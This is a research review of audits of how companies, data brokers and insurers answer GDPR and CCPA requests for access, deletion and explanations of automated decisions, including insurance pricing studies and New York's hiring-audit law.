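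The lowest satisfaction rate for ordinary access requests in Europe comes from noyb's April 2026 analysis of 121 requests connected to its cases since 2018. Of these, 16.5 percent received a satisfactory reply, 53.7 percent received an incomplete one and almost 30 percent received none. noyb included at most two requests per company so that a few frequent opponents would not dominate the result.

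Even with that limit, the sample is biased because it comes from legal cases. A poor reply to an access request can itself lead to a case, so a company that answers fully is less likely to end up in the sample. noyb also decided for itself which replies were satisfactory. But noyb's clients have legal help and can send several follow-ups, which pushes the figure up. noyb expects people without such support to do worse.

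Even so, noyb's figure is close to what Ausloos and Dewitte found in a sample that was not chosen for its legal disputes. About 70 percent of noyb's requests received some reply and 16.5 percent received a satisfactory one, compared with 74 and 22 percent of the students' requests. The audits covered different laws and periods and applied different standards, so the similarity could be a coincidence, but it suggests that incomplete replies are common outside noyb's cases too.

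These results are hard to reconcile with the view that most replies are reasonable, at least for stored data. An organisation may have good reasons to say little about how its pricing model works, but those reasons do not explain why it leaves a customer's location records out of a copy of her data.

### Requests that brokers receive more often

Organisations may have the excuse that they receive too few access requests to handle them well. *Let My Data Go* (Van Kempen, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, July 2026) gives some evidence on this. The researchers returned to California's registered brokers with two far more common requests. A deletion request asks the broker to erase a person's data, and an opt-out request tells it to stop selling or sharing them. In 2024 the brokers reported 58 million deletion requests, 99 million opt-outs and 4 million access requests.

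The researchers used two fictional Californians, one for each type of request. They sent 322 deletion requests. The law requires brokers to report the outcome, but only 97, or 30 percent, did so. The researchers could not send requests to another 86 brokers, because 45 provided no contact details for deletion requests, 33 had faulty forms and eight had websites that were down. Counting these as failures lowers the rate to 24 percent.

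The comparison with the earlier 57 percent is not entirely fair to the brokers. Three-quarters of the deletion requests went through online forms, and some brokers may have regarded the confirmation page as their reply. A broker could also have deleted data without saying so. Opt-outs are harder still to judge, because a broker does not have to reply if the person has some way to confirm that it processed the request. Because neither person existed, the study could not test whether brokers deleted data or stopped selling it. It did show that some replies were false, since about eight brokers reported deleting the data of a person they could not have held any data on.

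Even organisations that often handle requests evidently do not always answer them properly. The study also found that 22 percent of brokers demanded proof of identity from people opting out of the sale of their data. California bans these checks because stopping the sale does little harm even if the request comes from a stranger. The state's privacy regulator had recently fined the carmaker Ford $375,703 for excessive checks on people who wanted to opt out.

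### Identity checks as obstacle and safeguard

A careless reply to an access request can give one person's data to another. The GDPR lets a controller ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who is writing, and refuse the request if it can show that it is unable to identify the person. These rules protect the people in the database, but they also give a reluctant organisation a way to delay or avoid an answer.

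Urban and colleagues describe how demands for paperwork delayed replies. One advertising company waited seven days before asking for a signed affidavit. Five days after receiving it, the company said it would "start the process" and reply within 30 days. Eight companies counted the legal deadline from the day they had all the paperwork, although their privacy policies had not mentioned needing any. Two companies demanded an affidavit and a copy of an identity document, then said they held no data.

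Some companies asked for an identity document even though they could identify the requester's data only by a cookie. A passport does not show whose browser a cookie came from, and none of these companies explained how the document would help. Such a check is better counted as an obstacle, even if the company believed it was being careful.

To find out whether a data broker holds data about them, people have to send it personal information that it may not already have. In the 2024–2025 audit, six brokers received the researcher's full social security number, which a thief could use to open accounts in the researcher's name. Four of the six never replied. Four brokers also added the researcher's email address to their marketing lists, which the CCPA prohibits.

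Bufalieri and colleagues found that 8.9 percent of controllers disclosed personal data regardless of who was asking. Requiring an identity document did not prevent this, because the controllers could not properly tell whether someone had altered the copy. An audit that counts only replies would record the release of data to an impostor as a success.

Even confirming that data exist can reveal too much. In the study of IP addresses, one advertising company refused to hand over any data but confirmed that the addresses appeared in its logs. Adhatarao and colleagues regard this as a data breach, because they could have entered anyone's IP address. If the website of Alcoholics Anonymous answered the same way, a stranger could find out whether somebody using a particular IP address had visited it.

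How strict an identity check should be depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. The two brokers that held the most sensitive data, a credit report and a car insurance history, asked the researcher for more proof than most. They then sent the data, or a link to it, by post to the address on file. Despite these precautions, the insurance file disclosed details about the researcher's housemate, including seven of the eight characters of the housemate's driving licence number.

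For people who have an account, logging in is usually the simplest way to verify a request. It proves that the requester controls the account without giving the company any new information. Thirty-five of the app makers in the audit by Samarin and colleagues used this method, and two others accepted it after the researchers said they could not supply the documents the company wanted. The CCPA encourages this method but bars businesses from requiring anyone to open an account just to make a request.

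People without accounts have no equivalent way to show that data is theirs. Adhatarao and colleagues propose that internet providers issue certificates confirming who used an IP address and when, so that websites could check a requester's claim without collecting passports. During their study, they asked a provider for such a certificate and never received an answer.

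## What do organisations say when asked how a decision was made?

Organisations that receive an explanation request usually reply, but most describe only how they make decisions in general. In the largest study of such requests, 24 of 26 home insurers answered customers who asked how the company had set their premium, a higher response rate than in most audits of data requests. Twenty-one of the insurers named at least one factor behind the price, but only two told the customer which of her own details they had used to set it.

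Few researchers have tried this, and most of the evidence comes from insurance.

### How the insurance studies worked

The first study by Dexe and colleagues covered seven Swedish home insurers, which held 90 to 95 percent of the market. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe, Franke and colleagues, 2022) added five insurers in Denmark, four in Finland, four in the Netherlands and six in Poland. Its 26 insurers include the original seven, so the Swedish results should be counted only once. The Swedish letters went out between December 2018 and March 2019, and the rest between December 2020 and May 2021.

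Each insurer received only one letter, because several identical letters might have revealed the study. The letter came from a real customer, usually a colleague or acquaintance of the researchers. The customers cited Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR and asked how the insurer set their home insurance premium. They said the insurer could answer with mathematical formulas or a description, whichever would provide meaningful information about the logic.

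This letter tests explanations better than a general access request, because an insurer could not answer it properly by sending a copy of the customer's file. It was still fairly undemanding. The customers did not ask how much each factor counted or which of their details the insurer had used, so an insurer could think a general description was enough. They also wrote that the article should apply if the pricing was automated and used personal data, which allowed insurers to dispute both conditions.

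The researchers chose home insurance because companies sell similar policies, nearly every Swedish household has one, and volunteers would not have to share sensitive data such as health records. Franke (2021) gives another reason in *Transparenta algoritmer i försäkringsbranschen*, a Swedish report on the wider project. Insurers depend on trust because customers pay now for a service they may need years later. In a Swedish survey, 40 percent of people trusted insurers with their digital personal information, and only banks and the public sector scored higher. Franke thought the industry might serve as a model for less trusted ones.

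The pricing was probably not very complex either. Franke's project also interviewed people at four Swedish insurers and found the industry did not yet use AI in its core business. The replies therefore mostly show how companies explain conventional statistical pricing, which should be easier to explain than a neural network.

### How quickly the insurers answered

Twenty insurers answered within about a month, four took longer, and two, one Finnish and one Polish, never replied. The Polish insurer still had not answered three months after its deadline. The fastest reply took two hours and the slowest two and a half months, both from Swedish insurers. The median response time was 17 days in Denmark and seven and a half days in the Netherlands.

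The researchers left out two more Polish companies. One had a contact form that would not accept the request, and the other had trouble identifying the policyholder. Counting both as failures would lower the response rate from 92 to 86 percent.

Whether the slower replies were lawful depends on how strictly one reads the GDPR's requirement to answer "without undue delay". Franke argues that these were simple requests, so an insurer that needed more than a few working days should have given a reason. By that standard, two Swedish replies that took up to a month were probably unlawful, as was the one that took two and a half months. The 2022 paper is more lenient, concluding that only the slowest Swedish insurer and the two companies that did not reply clearly broke the law, although it reports that two Polish insurers missed the one-month deadline by a week or two.

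The replies ranged from 45 to 661 words, and two Danish insurers attached privacy policies of 10 and 20 pages. Franke found no obvious link between the quality of the Swedish replies and their length or response time.

### What the insurers disclosed

Dexe and colleagues recorded which of eleven pricing factors each insurer mentioned, such as the customer's address, age and past claims, and whether the insurer explained how it used each one. The table combines these records with their descriptions of individual replies.

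| What the insurer did | Number of insurers out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Replied | 24 |
| Named at least one factor behind the price | 21 |
| Explained how a factor affects the price | 4 |
| Told the customer which of her own details it had used | 2 |
| Did both of the last two | 1 |

The figure of 21 may be one too high, because the researchers coded two Dutch insurers as naming factors but mention only one when they describe the Dutch replies. The teams kept the replies in the country where they had collected them to protect the volunteers' privacy, and no researcher could read all five languages. Each team therefore had to code its own replies, although the teams discussed the coding together.

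Three insurers replied without naming any factor. One, in Poland, told the customer that it set premiums according to its current tariff and that the details were secret. The customer learned almost nothing, since an insurer's tariff is its system for setting prices.

Most insurers sent a list of factors. Dexe and colleagues reproduce a Swedish company's reply as typical. The company wrote that it used all the data it had access to, such as where the customer lived, how many people were in the household, how old the customer was, how long they had held a policy and how many claims they had made. It also used information about other customers, such as the number of claims from a particular area. It said a completely individual price was impossible because insurance spreads risk across a group. It declined to reveal its formulas and gave contact details for further questions.

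This reply is polite and readable, and it gives the customer more information than the Polish one did. It is also generic, because the company could have sent the same text to every policyholder. A customer with two past claims and a home in a high-risk area could not tell which of these had raised her premium more, or whether either had. Since the reply listed factors only as examples, she could not rule out that something else had mattered most.

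Four insurers, two Danish and two Swedish, went further and explained how some factors affected the price. One Danish company wrote that customers in neighbourhoods with few burglaries pay less than those in neighbourhoods with many. One Swedish company told its customer that being young and in a group with more accidents could raise the premium, while a long period without claims could lower it. Customers can apply such statements to themselves, but they still have to guess the size of each effect.

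The two insurers that used the customer's own details were Danish, and both disclosed the exact price reductions in the calculation. One listed entries such as two people in the household and a hard roof, but did not explain how it calculated the price. The customer could at least check these entries, and if she lived alone, she would have found an error. Freiesleben and colleagues think an error is one of three kinds of evidence that should persuade a company to reverse a decision.

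The other Danish insurer came closest to a meaningful explanation. Besides listing the customer's details and discounts, it said that it used statistical models to estimate the risk of a claim and charged more when the risk was higher. It gave flooding and burglary in the area as examples. Even this reply does not seem to have covered everything that goes into the price, and Dexe and colleagues found that none of the 26 insurers gave a complete account.

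### What the lists left out

The insurers that named any factors typically named about five of the eleven. Only one, in Sweden, named them all. Another Swedish company named just address and age, though it explained how it used them. No factor appeared in all seven Swedish replies.

Some of the omissions are hard to explain by differences in pricing. Only one Swedish insurer mentioned the deductible (the part of a loss the customer pays) or the maximum sum the policy covers. Franke points out that any serious method of pricing insurance has to include both. The insurers may have thought them too obvious to mention, since customers can find them in their own policies. But they are among the few factors a customer can easily change, so leaving them out makes the explanation less useful to someone who wants to pay less.

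Dexe and colleagues also compared the replies with four styles of explanation from earlier research. Nearly all the insurers used a partial version of one style, which lists the inputs and how much each one matters. They gave the inputs but rarely their importance. The researchers found no clear example of the other three styles:

- telling the customer what would have to change for the result to be different
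- comparing her with a similar customer
- showing how the company treats people in the same groups as her

The first of these is close to the counterfactuals that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended in 2017. The insurers gave no such explanations, which weakens the possible defence that they had to protect their formulas. They could have kept the formulas secret and still told a customer what she would pay with a higher deductible.

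The quality of a reply did not depend on the kind of company that sent it. Large insurers did no better than small ones, and the single start-up was as open as its older competitors. Insurers owned by their customers gave replies similar to those of other insurers, even though they have less reason to keep secrets from their customers. The Danish companies seemed slightly more forthcoming, though with five companies this could easily be chance.

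### German customers and the replies they received

Franke suggested testing whether replies are meaningful by asking recipients whether they understand more than they did before. Researchers did something similar in Germany in the spring of 2021 with twelve customers of eleven household insurers, including nine of the country's ten largest. They visited the customers at home, watched them look for a way to submit a request, and later returned to read the reply with them. None of the twelve said they had used their right to information before.

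The customers first had to find out where to send the request. Many looked near the top of the insurer's website, under headings such as "customer portal" or "consumer rights", and needed several minutes to find the data protection link at the bottom of the page. One insurer described people's rights only in a PDF several pages long. All twelve customers eventually sent the request, using a standard letter from the researchers, but the researchers doubted that people would keep searching in real life. The Swedish study and its successor do not measure this obstacle, because their volunteers started with a finished letter and instructions to send it.

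Ten of the eleven insurers replied, nine within the one-month limit and one after more than four months. Their replies ranged from three sentences to six pages. The eleventh insurer's customer telephoned after two months and learned that no employee read the data protection mailbox. He sent the request again to the company's main address but had still received no reply when the study ended.

Several replies did not address the question. One insurer sent a form asking the customer to consent to advertising. Another sent all the personal data it held on the customer, including the name of the adviser who had sold the policy, but nothing about automated decisions. It had apparently treated the request for an explanation as an ordinary data request. A third referred its customer to an article in the German insurance industry's code of conduct. When she looked it up, she found only that insurers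 use statistics to estimate how likely claims are and how much they will cost.

One insurer wrote that it had not made any automated decisions about the customer, who had no way to check this.

Four of the eleven insurers gave some information about the data they used and the logic behind the price. The best reply listed all the information the company said it had used, with figures and percentages showing how much some factors counted. The customer could use it to see which changes might lower the price and, in principle, to compare the insurer with others. This is strong evidence that an insurer can explain a premium in some detail without publishing its full formula.

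In the German study, two customers also wrote to the same insurer, a duplication that Dexe and colleagues had avoided. One received only a list of factors, while the other received an outline of the calculation. The insurer sets an area-based charge for each risk the policy covers, multiplies it by the size of the home, subtracts any discounts and adds tax. The second reply was more informative, though neither applied the method to the customer's own data.

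Both customers had used the same letter and email address, and four different people had signed the replies, so the difference probably came from the employees who handled the requests. The insurer cannot blame the technology for the less detailed answer. One pair of letters cannot show how common this is, but it does show that one customer's reply may not reflect what a company is able or willing to explain.

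The German results do not fit into the table above because the researchers used the replies mainly to prompt discussion and did not score them systematically. Customers whose insurers had not addressed the question were more uncertain after reading the reply than before.

### Replies from other industries

There is less evidence from outside insurance, and it is more negative. For *Dude, where's my data?*, Sørum and Presthus (2020) contacted 15 randomly selected companies that sell to Norwegian consumers and asked about the right of access and the right to data portability, which lets people get their data in a form they can take to another provider. Most companies answered before the deadline, but none explained its algorithms or automated decisions, according to Dexe and colleagues.

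The 15 companies did not necessarily refuse to explain a decision. The question about automated decisions was a small part of a request covering two broad rights, and some of the companies may not have made any such decisions. Sørum and Presthus found that companies did not seem to distinguish between the two rights, which suggests that many sent a standard package of data whatever the customer had asked for. Dexe and colleagues followed Sørum and Presthus's advice to cite the specific provision, and most of the insurers then said at least something about their pricing. More precise wording may have helped, though the industries and countries also differed.

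The lawyer Theodora Firingou asked Facebook, YouTube, LinkedIn, Spotify and Netflix how they chose recommended content and targeted advertisements. The requests were part of a master's thesis, which Firingou summarised for the digital rights group Homo Digitalis. The companies' privacy policies were easy to find, but the right contacts were harder to find, and getting an answer took persistence and legal knowledge. The explanations were generic, fragmentary and sometimes misleading. Some companies declined to explain fully, citing trade secrets or arguing that the law did not cover their systems.

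Firingou judged these replies by a demanding reading of the GDPR, under which even targeted advertising can affect a person significantly enough to require an explanation, and trade secrets never justify withholding one. Many lawyers would disagree with at least one of these positions. The summary does not give results for each company, so it is unclear how many of the five sent a generic reply and how many refused. But the complaint that explanations were generic does not depend on that reading, and it matches what most of the insurers sent.

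### What regulators think companies provide

Custers and Heijne instead asked data protection authorities what companies usually disclose. They surveyed the authorities of 30 European countries between December 2020 and July 2021, and 21 responded. The researchers asked whether controllers provide each of several types of information when a request involves automated decisions or complex algorithms, and which types are essential for the information to be meaningful.

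| Type of information | Authorities that say controllers provide it | Authorities that consider it essential |
|---|---|---|
| Login details for viewing the data directly | 6 of 10 (60%) | 44% |
| Data collected from the person | 12 of 12 (100%) | 88% |
| Data obtained from other sources | 7 of 11 (64%) | 81% |
| Data inferred about the person | 8 of 12 (67%) | 81% |
| Categories or profiles the person was placed in | 7 of 12 (58%) | 88% |
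| Description of how the algorithm works | 3 of 10 (30%) | 69% |
| The algorithm's code | 0 of 10 (0%) | 6% |

The largest gap between what authorities consider essential and what controllers provide concerns the description of how the algorithm works. Of the authorities that answered each question, 69 percent considered this description essential, and 70 percent (seven of ten) said that controllers do not provide it. Almost nobody thought that people need the code.

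These figures are regulators' impressions, based on little evidence. Nine of the 21 authorities left the question about current practice blank. Only those in Malta and Spain mentioned any complaints about automated decisions, one each. The Spanish complaint came from someone whose credit card application had failed. Custers and Heijne acknowledge that an authority may never hear about a poor reply, because many people give up without complaining and others cannot tell that anything is missing.

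Two of the roughly 16 authorities that said what they considered essential left out the data a company collects from the person, although that is the least controversial part of the right of access. About five left out the description of how the algorithm works, although the GDPR expressly requires meaningful information about the logic. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question.

The survey also asked whether controllers explain the significance and expected consequences of a decision, which the insurance studies hardly examined. Only one of eight authorities said that controllers list the advantages and disadvantages for the person, and two of nine said that they describe possible scenarios. Two of eight said that controllers quantify how significant the consequences are. The authorities split four to four on whether controllers tailor this information to the individual.

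A home insurance customer already knows the main consequence, which is the price on her bill. The missing information may matter more to someone with a low credit score, who may not know which other companies will see the score or what they will do with it.

Custers and Heijne also interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, who confirmed the gap between what people need and what they receive. None said that companies routinely quantify the consequences. But privacy organisations mostly see disputes, so they may underestimate how often companies give good answers.

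### No comparable studies of newer AI systems

There seem to be no published studies from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers sent a series of explanation requests to lenders, employers that use hiring software, work platforms or providers of generative AI. The most recent requests with a known date are the Finnish and German ones from spring 2021.

*Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) examines how large online services, including Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, answer requests for personal data. It notes that few researchers study access requests and the replies to them. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* does deal with explanations, but it relies on cases that reached a court or a regulator. Those cases show what happens when someone challenges a poor answer, but they leave out everyone who accepted the first reply or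 gave up.

The best evidence on ordinary explanation requests concerns home insurance premiums, and it predates both the CJEU's 2025 ruling and the widespread use of generative AI. Nobody seems to have measured whether companies' explanations have become fuller since the court confirmed the duty to give them.

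## Why are the explanations thin?

An organisation that sends a vague explanation may be unwilling or unable to say more, or under no legal duty to do so. The replies show signs of all three. Technical inability is the least convincing cause, at least for insurance prices and simple credit scores. It is harder to tell whether companies hold back deliberately or have never worked out what to tell people.

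Each cause would produce a different pattern. If companies are unwilling to explain, those that cite secrecy would disclose the least, and some would contradict their own documents. If they are unable to explain, they would explain simple models well and complex ones badly. If they have no duty to explain, they would tell the customer so, give everyone the same answer, and disclose least where the legal text is narrowest.

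### Six ways of withholding an explanation

The 26 home insurers in five countries withheld information in six main ways, often combining several in one letter. Most customers still learned something.

| Way of withholding | Example | What the customer still learned |
|---|---|---|
| Denying that any automated decision was made | A Danish insurer denied using automated decision-making to set prices | That local burglary rates and valuable possessions affect the price |
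| Calling the price an offer | A Finnish insurer wrote that a price is an offer to a customer and not a decision | That the home's location and living area were major factors |
| Pointing to an employee | Another Finnish insurer wrote that software helps calculate the price but an insurance officer makes the final decision | That the company used profiling, but not how it affected the price |
| Pleading business secrecy | A Polish insurer called the details of its tariff secret | Almost nothing |
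| Sending long documents | Two Danish insurers attached privacy policies of 10 and 20 pages | How the companies handle personal data in general |
| Describing the system in general terms | A Swedish insurer listed examples of factors that could apply to any customer | Which kinds of data might matter |

At least four of the 24 insurers that replied disputed that they had made an automated decision. Besides the three in the table, a Polish company wrote that its software had an "auxiliary, not a decisive, function". If these statements are true, the companies may have had no duty to explain the price, and the Danish insurer may have explained more than it had to. But the Danish insurer's customer had no way to find out whether software had set the price, and the explanation she received reads like a description of an algorithm.

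A company can also change its account of how much people are involved in its decisions. *Please understand we cannot provide further information* (Wulf and Seizov, 2022) describes a 2021 case in which Uber drivers asked about the logic behind the cancellation of their contracts for fraud. Uber's privacy statement indicated that software made such decisions alone. In court, Uber argued that its employees were significantly involved in the EU and the UK.

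### Secrecy is a poor sign of evasion

Many insurers, especially in Poland and the Netherlands, cited business secrecy. These insurers did not always disclose less than the others, which suggests that they were not mainly using secrecy to avoid the question. One Danish company withheld its formula as a trade secret, but confirmed that it calculated the price automatically and gave examples of the data it used. Some insurers that never mentioned secrecy gave equally vague answers.

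The plea may be an honest attempt to protect one sensitive part of an otherwise open answer. This weakens the view that insurers were evading their duty but does not refute it, because a company can also evade a question by sending a few examples that look like a full answer.

Such claims are hard to assess when companies do not justify them. Another Danish insurer wrote that it could not share its actuary's models and gave no reason. France's data protection authority told Custers and Heijne that organisations sometimes claim trade secrecy without explaining how disclosure would harm them. The authority says they must give reasons for a refusal.

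Custers and Heijne also asked the other authorities whether organisations cite trade secrets or intellectual property when people complain about access requests. Ten of the 21 authorities had seen this, four had not, six had no information, and Liechtenstein's had received no complaints about access. The survey did not ask how often it happens, though Bulgaria's authority called it rare. In Germany, companies generally do it only when a request affects the algorithm or the details of a score, which is the information someone asking for an explanation wants.

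Some companies may believe the law lets them withhold explanations. According to Custers and Heijne, Hungarian law gives trade secrets absolute protection and counts pricing as a trade secret. An insurer there could refuse to explain a premium and think it was complying with the law.

But secrecy does not explain which information organisations tend to leave out. In the survey by Custers and Heijne, more authorities said that organisations disclose a customer's risk category than said that organisations describe how their algorithms work, even though the category can be commercially valuable. A company worried mainly about its secrets could give a harmless general description and withhold the category. An unprepared company would disclose the category, which it can copy from a database, and leave out the description, which somebody has to write. Still, this is only a hint that lack of preparation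 matters more than secrecy.

### Some companies explain complex models

Insurers could hardly blame the technology for their thin explanations, because in 2021 they mostly used conventional statistics to set prices. Wulf and Seizov tested a wider range of organisations by writing to 100 companies and public bodies operating in Germany to ask how they used AI, algorithms and automated decisions. They or their colleagues were already customers of most of these organisations. The letters asked about general practices, not a particular decision.

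Only 18 organisations gave a full answer. Another 45 acknowledged some automated processing without fully explaining it, six gave unclear answers, and 31 said they made no automated decisions.

Twenty-two companies disclosed that they used automated credit checks. Twelve of them gave no details. Nine described their method only as a "mathematical-statistical procedure", though three of those also named the types of data involved. Only the online shop Mister Spex disclosed both its method and its data. It used logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical technique, to estimate the likelihood of payment problems from a customer's address and past payments.

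The taxi app FreeNow gave a clear explanation of the "random forest" it used to decide whether a customer could pay through the app. This type of model combines the results of many decision trees and is more complex than regression. Complexity may still be an obstacle, since the more detailed explanations of credit checks all involved regression. But a company that cannot explain its model can still list the data that go into it. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit scoring agency, chose to treat even its input data as a trade secret. It had some legal support for this, since Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2014 that SCHUFA could keep its scoring method secret.

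Two other companies asked customers to understand their refusal to explain. Lufthansa wrote that it "understandably" could not explain its automated payment checks for security reasons. Security is a better argument than secrecy alone, because a fraudster could use the details to get around the checks. Advanzia Bank also declined to share the logic of the software it used to set credit card limits, though a customer with a low limit has an obvious interest in knowing why.

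### Staff may not know the answer

The employee who answers a request may not understand the company's model, even if others at the company do. Of the 100 requests Wulf and Seizov sent, customer service staff handled 37, data protection officers handled 31, and lawyers handled eight. In 32 cases the organisation copied its privacy policy into the reply or referred to it. One online newspaper's answer, including its policy, was more than 19,000 words long.

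Companies in the same business also gave very different accounts of what they did. British Airways and Delta reported no automated processing. Finnair said it placed customers in segments based on their travel history, and Ryanair described software that assigns seats to keep the aircraft balanced. Lufthansa mentioned checks for creditworthiness and stolen cards. Because airlines do such similar work, Wulf and Seizov think a full account would probably combine all the answers. Two car-sharing companies, DriveNow and WeShare, said they used no algorithms, which is hard to believe because they have to track their cars.

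Wulf and Seizov think that insurers' omissions probably reflect a lack of clear standards more than an intention to hide anything. The same insurer gave two German customers different explanations, which supports this view, because a policy of secrecy should have produced equally vague letters. But the suspicious answers in the study mostly understate how much companies automate. One online shop replied that third-party cookies were its only automated processing, although its privacy policy also mentioned software that filters messages for spam and scams. Confused employees should sometimes overstate automation too, though researchers would find that harder to notice.

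The study of twelve German insurance customers is less charitable. It compares the insurers' practices with known "deceptive patterns", designs that steer people away from what they are trying to do. It classes replies that ignored the question about automated decisions as misdirection, and the referral to the industry code as information overload. The referral also cited Article 10, when the relevant passage was in Article 13. Replies that gave only "examples" of pricing factors could leave people uninformed by making a partial answer seem complete.

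These labels describe what happens to the customer and reveal little about the company's motives. A request sent to an email address that nobody reads will fail whether the company planned it that way or forgot about the address. Citing the wrong article seems more likely to be careless than deliberate. Only two of the eleven German insurers invoked trade secrecy, and the researchers concluded that doing so was not a common practice among the large companies.

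### The duty differs between translations

A thin reply may also be lawful. Wulf and Seizov judged that 57 of the 100 replies were clear and complete enough to satisfy the GDPR, although only 18 fully explained the organisation's automated processing.

How much a company must explain depends partly on how Article 15(1)(h) is read. The provision mentions automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22" and requires information about the logic "at least in those cases". On a narrow reading, companies have to explain only the decisions that Article 22 covers. Custers and Heijne favour a broad reading, which extends the duty to other automated decisions.

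The researchers who studied the 26 insurers found that translations of the GDPR lean in different directions:

| Language | Relevant wording | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| English | "at least in those cases" | Narrow |
| Dutch | Close to the English | Narrow |
| Danish | Close to the English, but with "as a minimum" | Narrow, with more room for the broad reading |
| Swedish | No comma after the word for "profiling" | Broad |
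| Polish | "Referred to" seems to apply only to profiling | Broad |
| Finnish | "Among other things" before the reference to Article 22 | Broad |

All the official versions have equal legal force, so a Dutch insurer cannot rely on the Dutch text alone, nor can a Swedish customer rely only on the missing comma. Recital 63, which is not binding, supports the broad reading because it mentions the logic of "any automatic personal data processing". The researchers had assumed the broad reading when they wrote the original Swedish letter, and noticed the alternative only when they began working with colleagues abroad. Company lawyers could have adopted the narrow reading in equally good faith.

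On the narrow reading, some of the insurers' thin replies may have been lawful. But the differences in wording do not seem to have determined the replies. If they had, insurers in Finland, Poland and Sweden should have disclosed more than those in Denmark and the Netherlands. Instead, the Danish insurers were slightly more forthcoming than the rest, and Polish ones often cited secrecy. Two of the three Finnish insurers that replied denied making an automated decision, although the Finnish text gives them less reason to think this settles the matter. With only four to seven companies in each country, the comparison could easily miss a small effect.

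A company that believes it has no duty to explain can also tell the customer so. Some insurers did, but others sent a list of factors without disputing the duty.

### New York employers decide whether the law applies

An organisation takes little risk in deciding that a law does not apply to it if nobody can check. Employers are in this position under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. Those that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for racial and gender bias. They must also publish the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

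The law covers only software that replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same product differently, and only one of them has to publish an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the software.

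For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students spent up to half an hour per company searching the websites and job listings of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The students could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. An employer with nothing on its website might not use such software, might consider its software exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have chosen not to publish a finished audit. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance."

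Consumer Reports wrote to the employers to check the findings, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its software was not covered. The Danish insurer likewise explained its pricing after denying that it had made an automated decision.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts, including auditors, about the law. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools so much that most companies considered theirs exempt. This makes it harder to tell which companies don't have to disclose and which don't want to, since an exemption may exist only because companies asked for it.

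Several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to publish it. *Null Compliance* suggests that these employers feared an unfavourable result could be used against them in a discrimination case. A common rule of thumb in US employment law treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Only nine of the 386 comparisons in the published audits fell below that level, although auditors said that many tools on the market do. Employers with bad results may be keeping them private.

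Later reviews suggest that employers faced little risk of enforcement by the city. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit available by early November 2024 and found 44 reports. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Three-quarters of the test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the department.

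The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In a November note, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

Explanation requests are only partly comparable, because Local Law 144 requires employers to publish information without being asked. A person who requests an explanation at least gets the company to state its position. But if the company replies that it made no automated decision, she can check this no better than the students could.

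### Company records could separate the causes

The students could see only that most employers had published nothing. It took auditors who had worked for those employers to reveal that some were holding back finished audits. Similar evidence from inside insurers, banks and other companies would help to explain their thin replies:

- **Pricing and scoring records** would show whether staff can reproduce a customer's result and identify which details changed it. If they can, the company is able to explain. Two Polish insurers came close to admitting this when they told customers that insurers must give their regulator information on their tariffs and the grounds for them.
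- **Records of human review** would show how often employees change the result that the software suggests. An insurance officer who approves every price unchanged is weak support for the claim that a person made the decision.
- **Legal advice and draft replies** would show what the company believed at the time. Advice from before the request that no duty applied would suggest an honest legal position. A detailed draft that somebody later cut down would suggest unwillingness, and the absence of any guidance would suggest neglect.
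- **Information given to others** would test claims of secrecy. A company cannot easily call a pricing factor secret if it freely shares it with brokers.

Neglect and unwillingness would still be hard to tell apart in some companies, because managers may leave staff without guidance when they face no penalty for vague replies. Both should become less common if regulators start to impose fines. A company that truly cannot explain its model would still be unable to after a fine, unless it switched to a simpler model.

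## Do courts, regulators and collective requests turn refusals into explanations?

Courts have ordered companies to explain credit scores and dismissals, but usually years after the person asked. There is little record of anyone receiving a good explanation as a result. Outside the courts, some companies send fuller copies of people's data than they did in 2018, while others have hardly changed.

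### Asking the same companies again

Most audits contact each organisation once, so they cannot show whether its replies improve over time. For *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann set up user profiles in 225 apps popular in Germany and sent access requests to the same vendors in 2015, 2018 and 2019, before and after the GDPR took effect.

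The Weizenbaum Institute's *Computer Scientists on Undercover Mission* (2020) reports that the share of acceptable replies from vendors fell from 53 percent in 2018 to 41 percent in 2019. A reply was acceptable if the vendor sent the data or gave a credible reason for no longer having any. The lowest share in any round was 15 percent, apparently in 2015. Vendors therefore did much better around the time the GDPR took effect, then lost part of the gain within a year, although the researchers had expected a further rise. Urban and colleagues saw a similar drop among online advertising companies, fewer of which gave access in September 2018 than in June. Perhaps companies prepared for the GDPR's first months and then lost interest, but neither study tested this.

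In each round, 19 to 26 percent of vendors did not reply or were unreachable, and 7 to 13 percent of replies contained deceptive or misleading statements. About three-quarters of vendors did not check who was asking, and one sent the researchers another person's sensitive data. But the data became easier to understand over the four years. Kröger and colleagues expect poor results as long as vendors take requests by email and process them by hand.

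In *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure* (2016), an earlier study by Lindemann and Herrmann, the share of app vendors that had answered satisfactorily rose from 22 percent after the first enquiry to 43 percent after a second, more formal one. Among German vendors it rose from 44 to 74 percent. About a fifth of all the vendors could therefore have answered properly the first time but did not. The second letter was both a reminder and a firmer demand, so the study cannot show which of the two worked.

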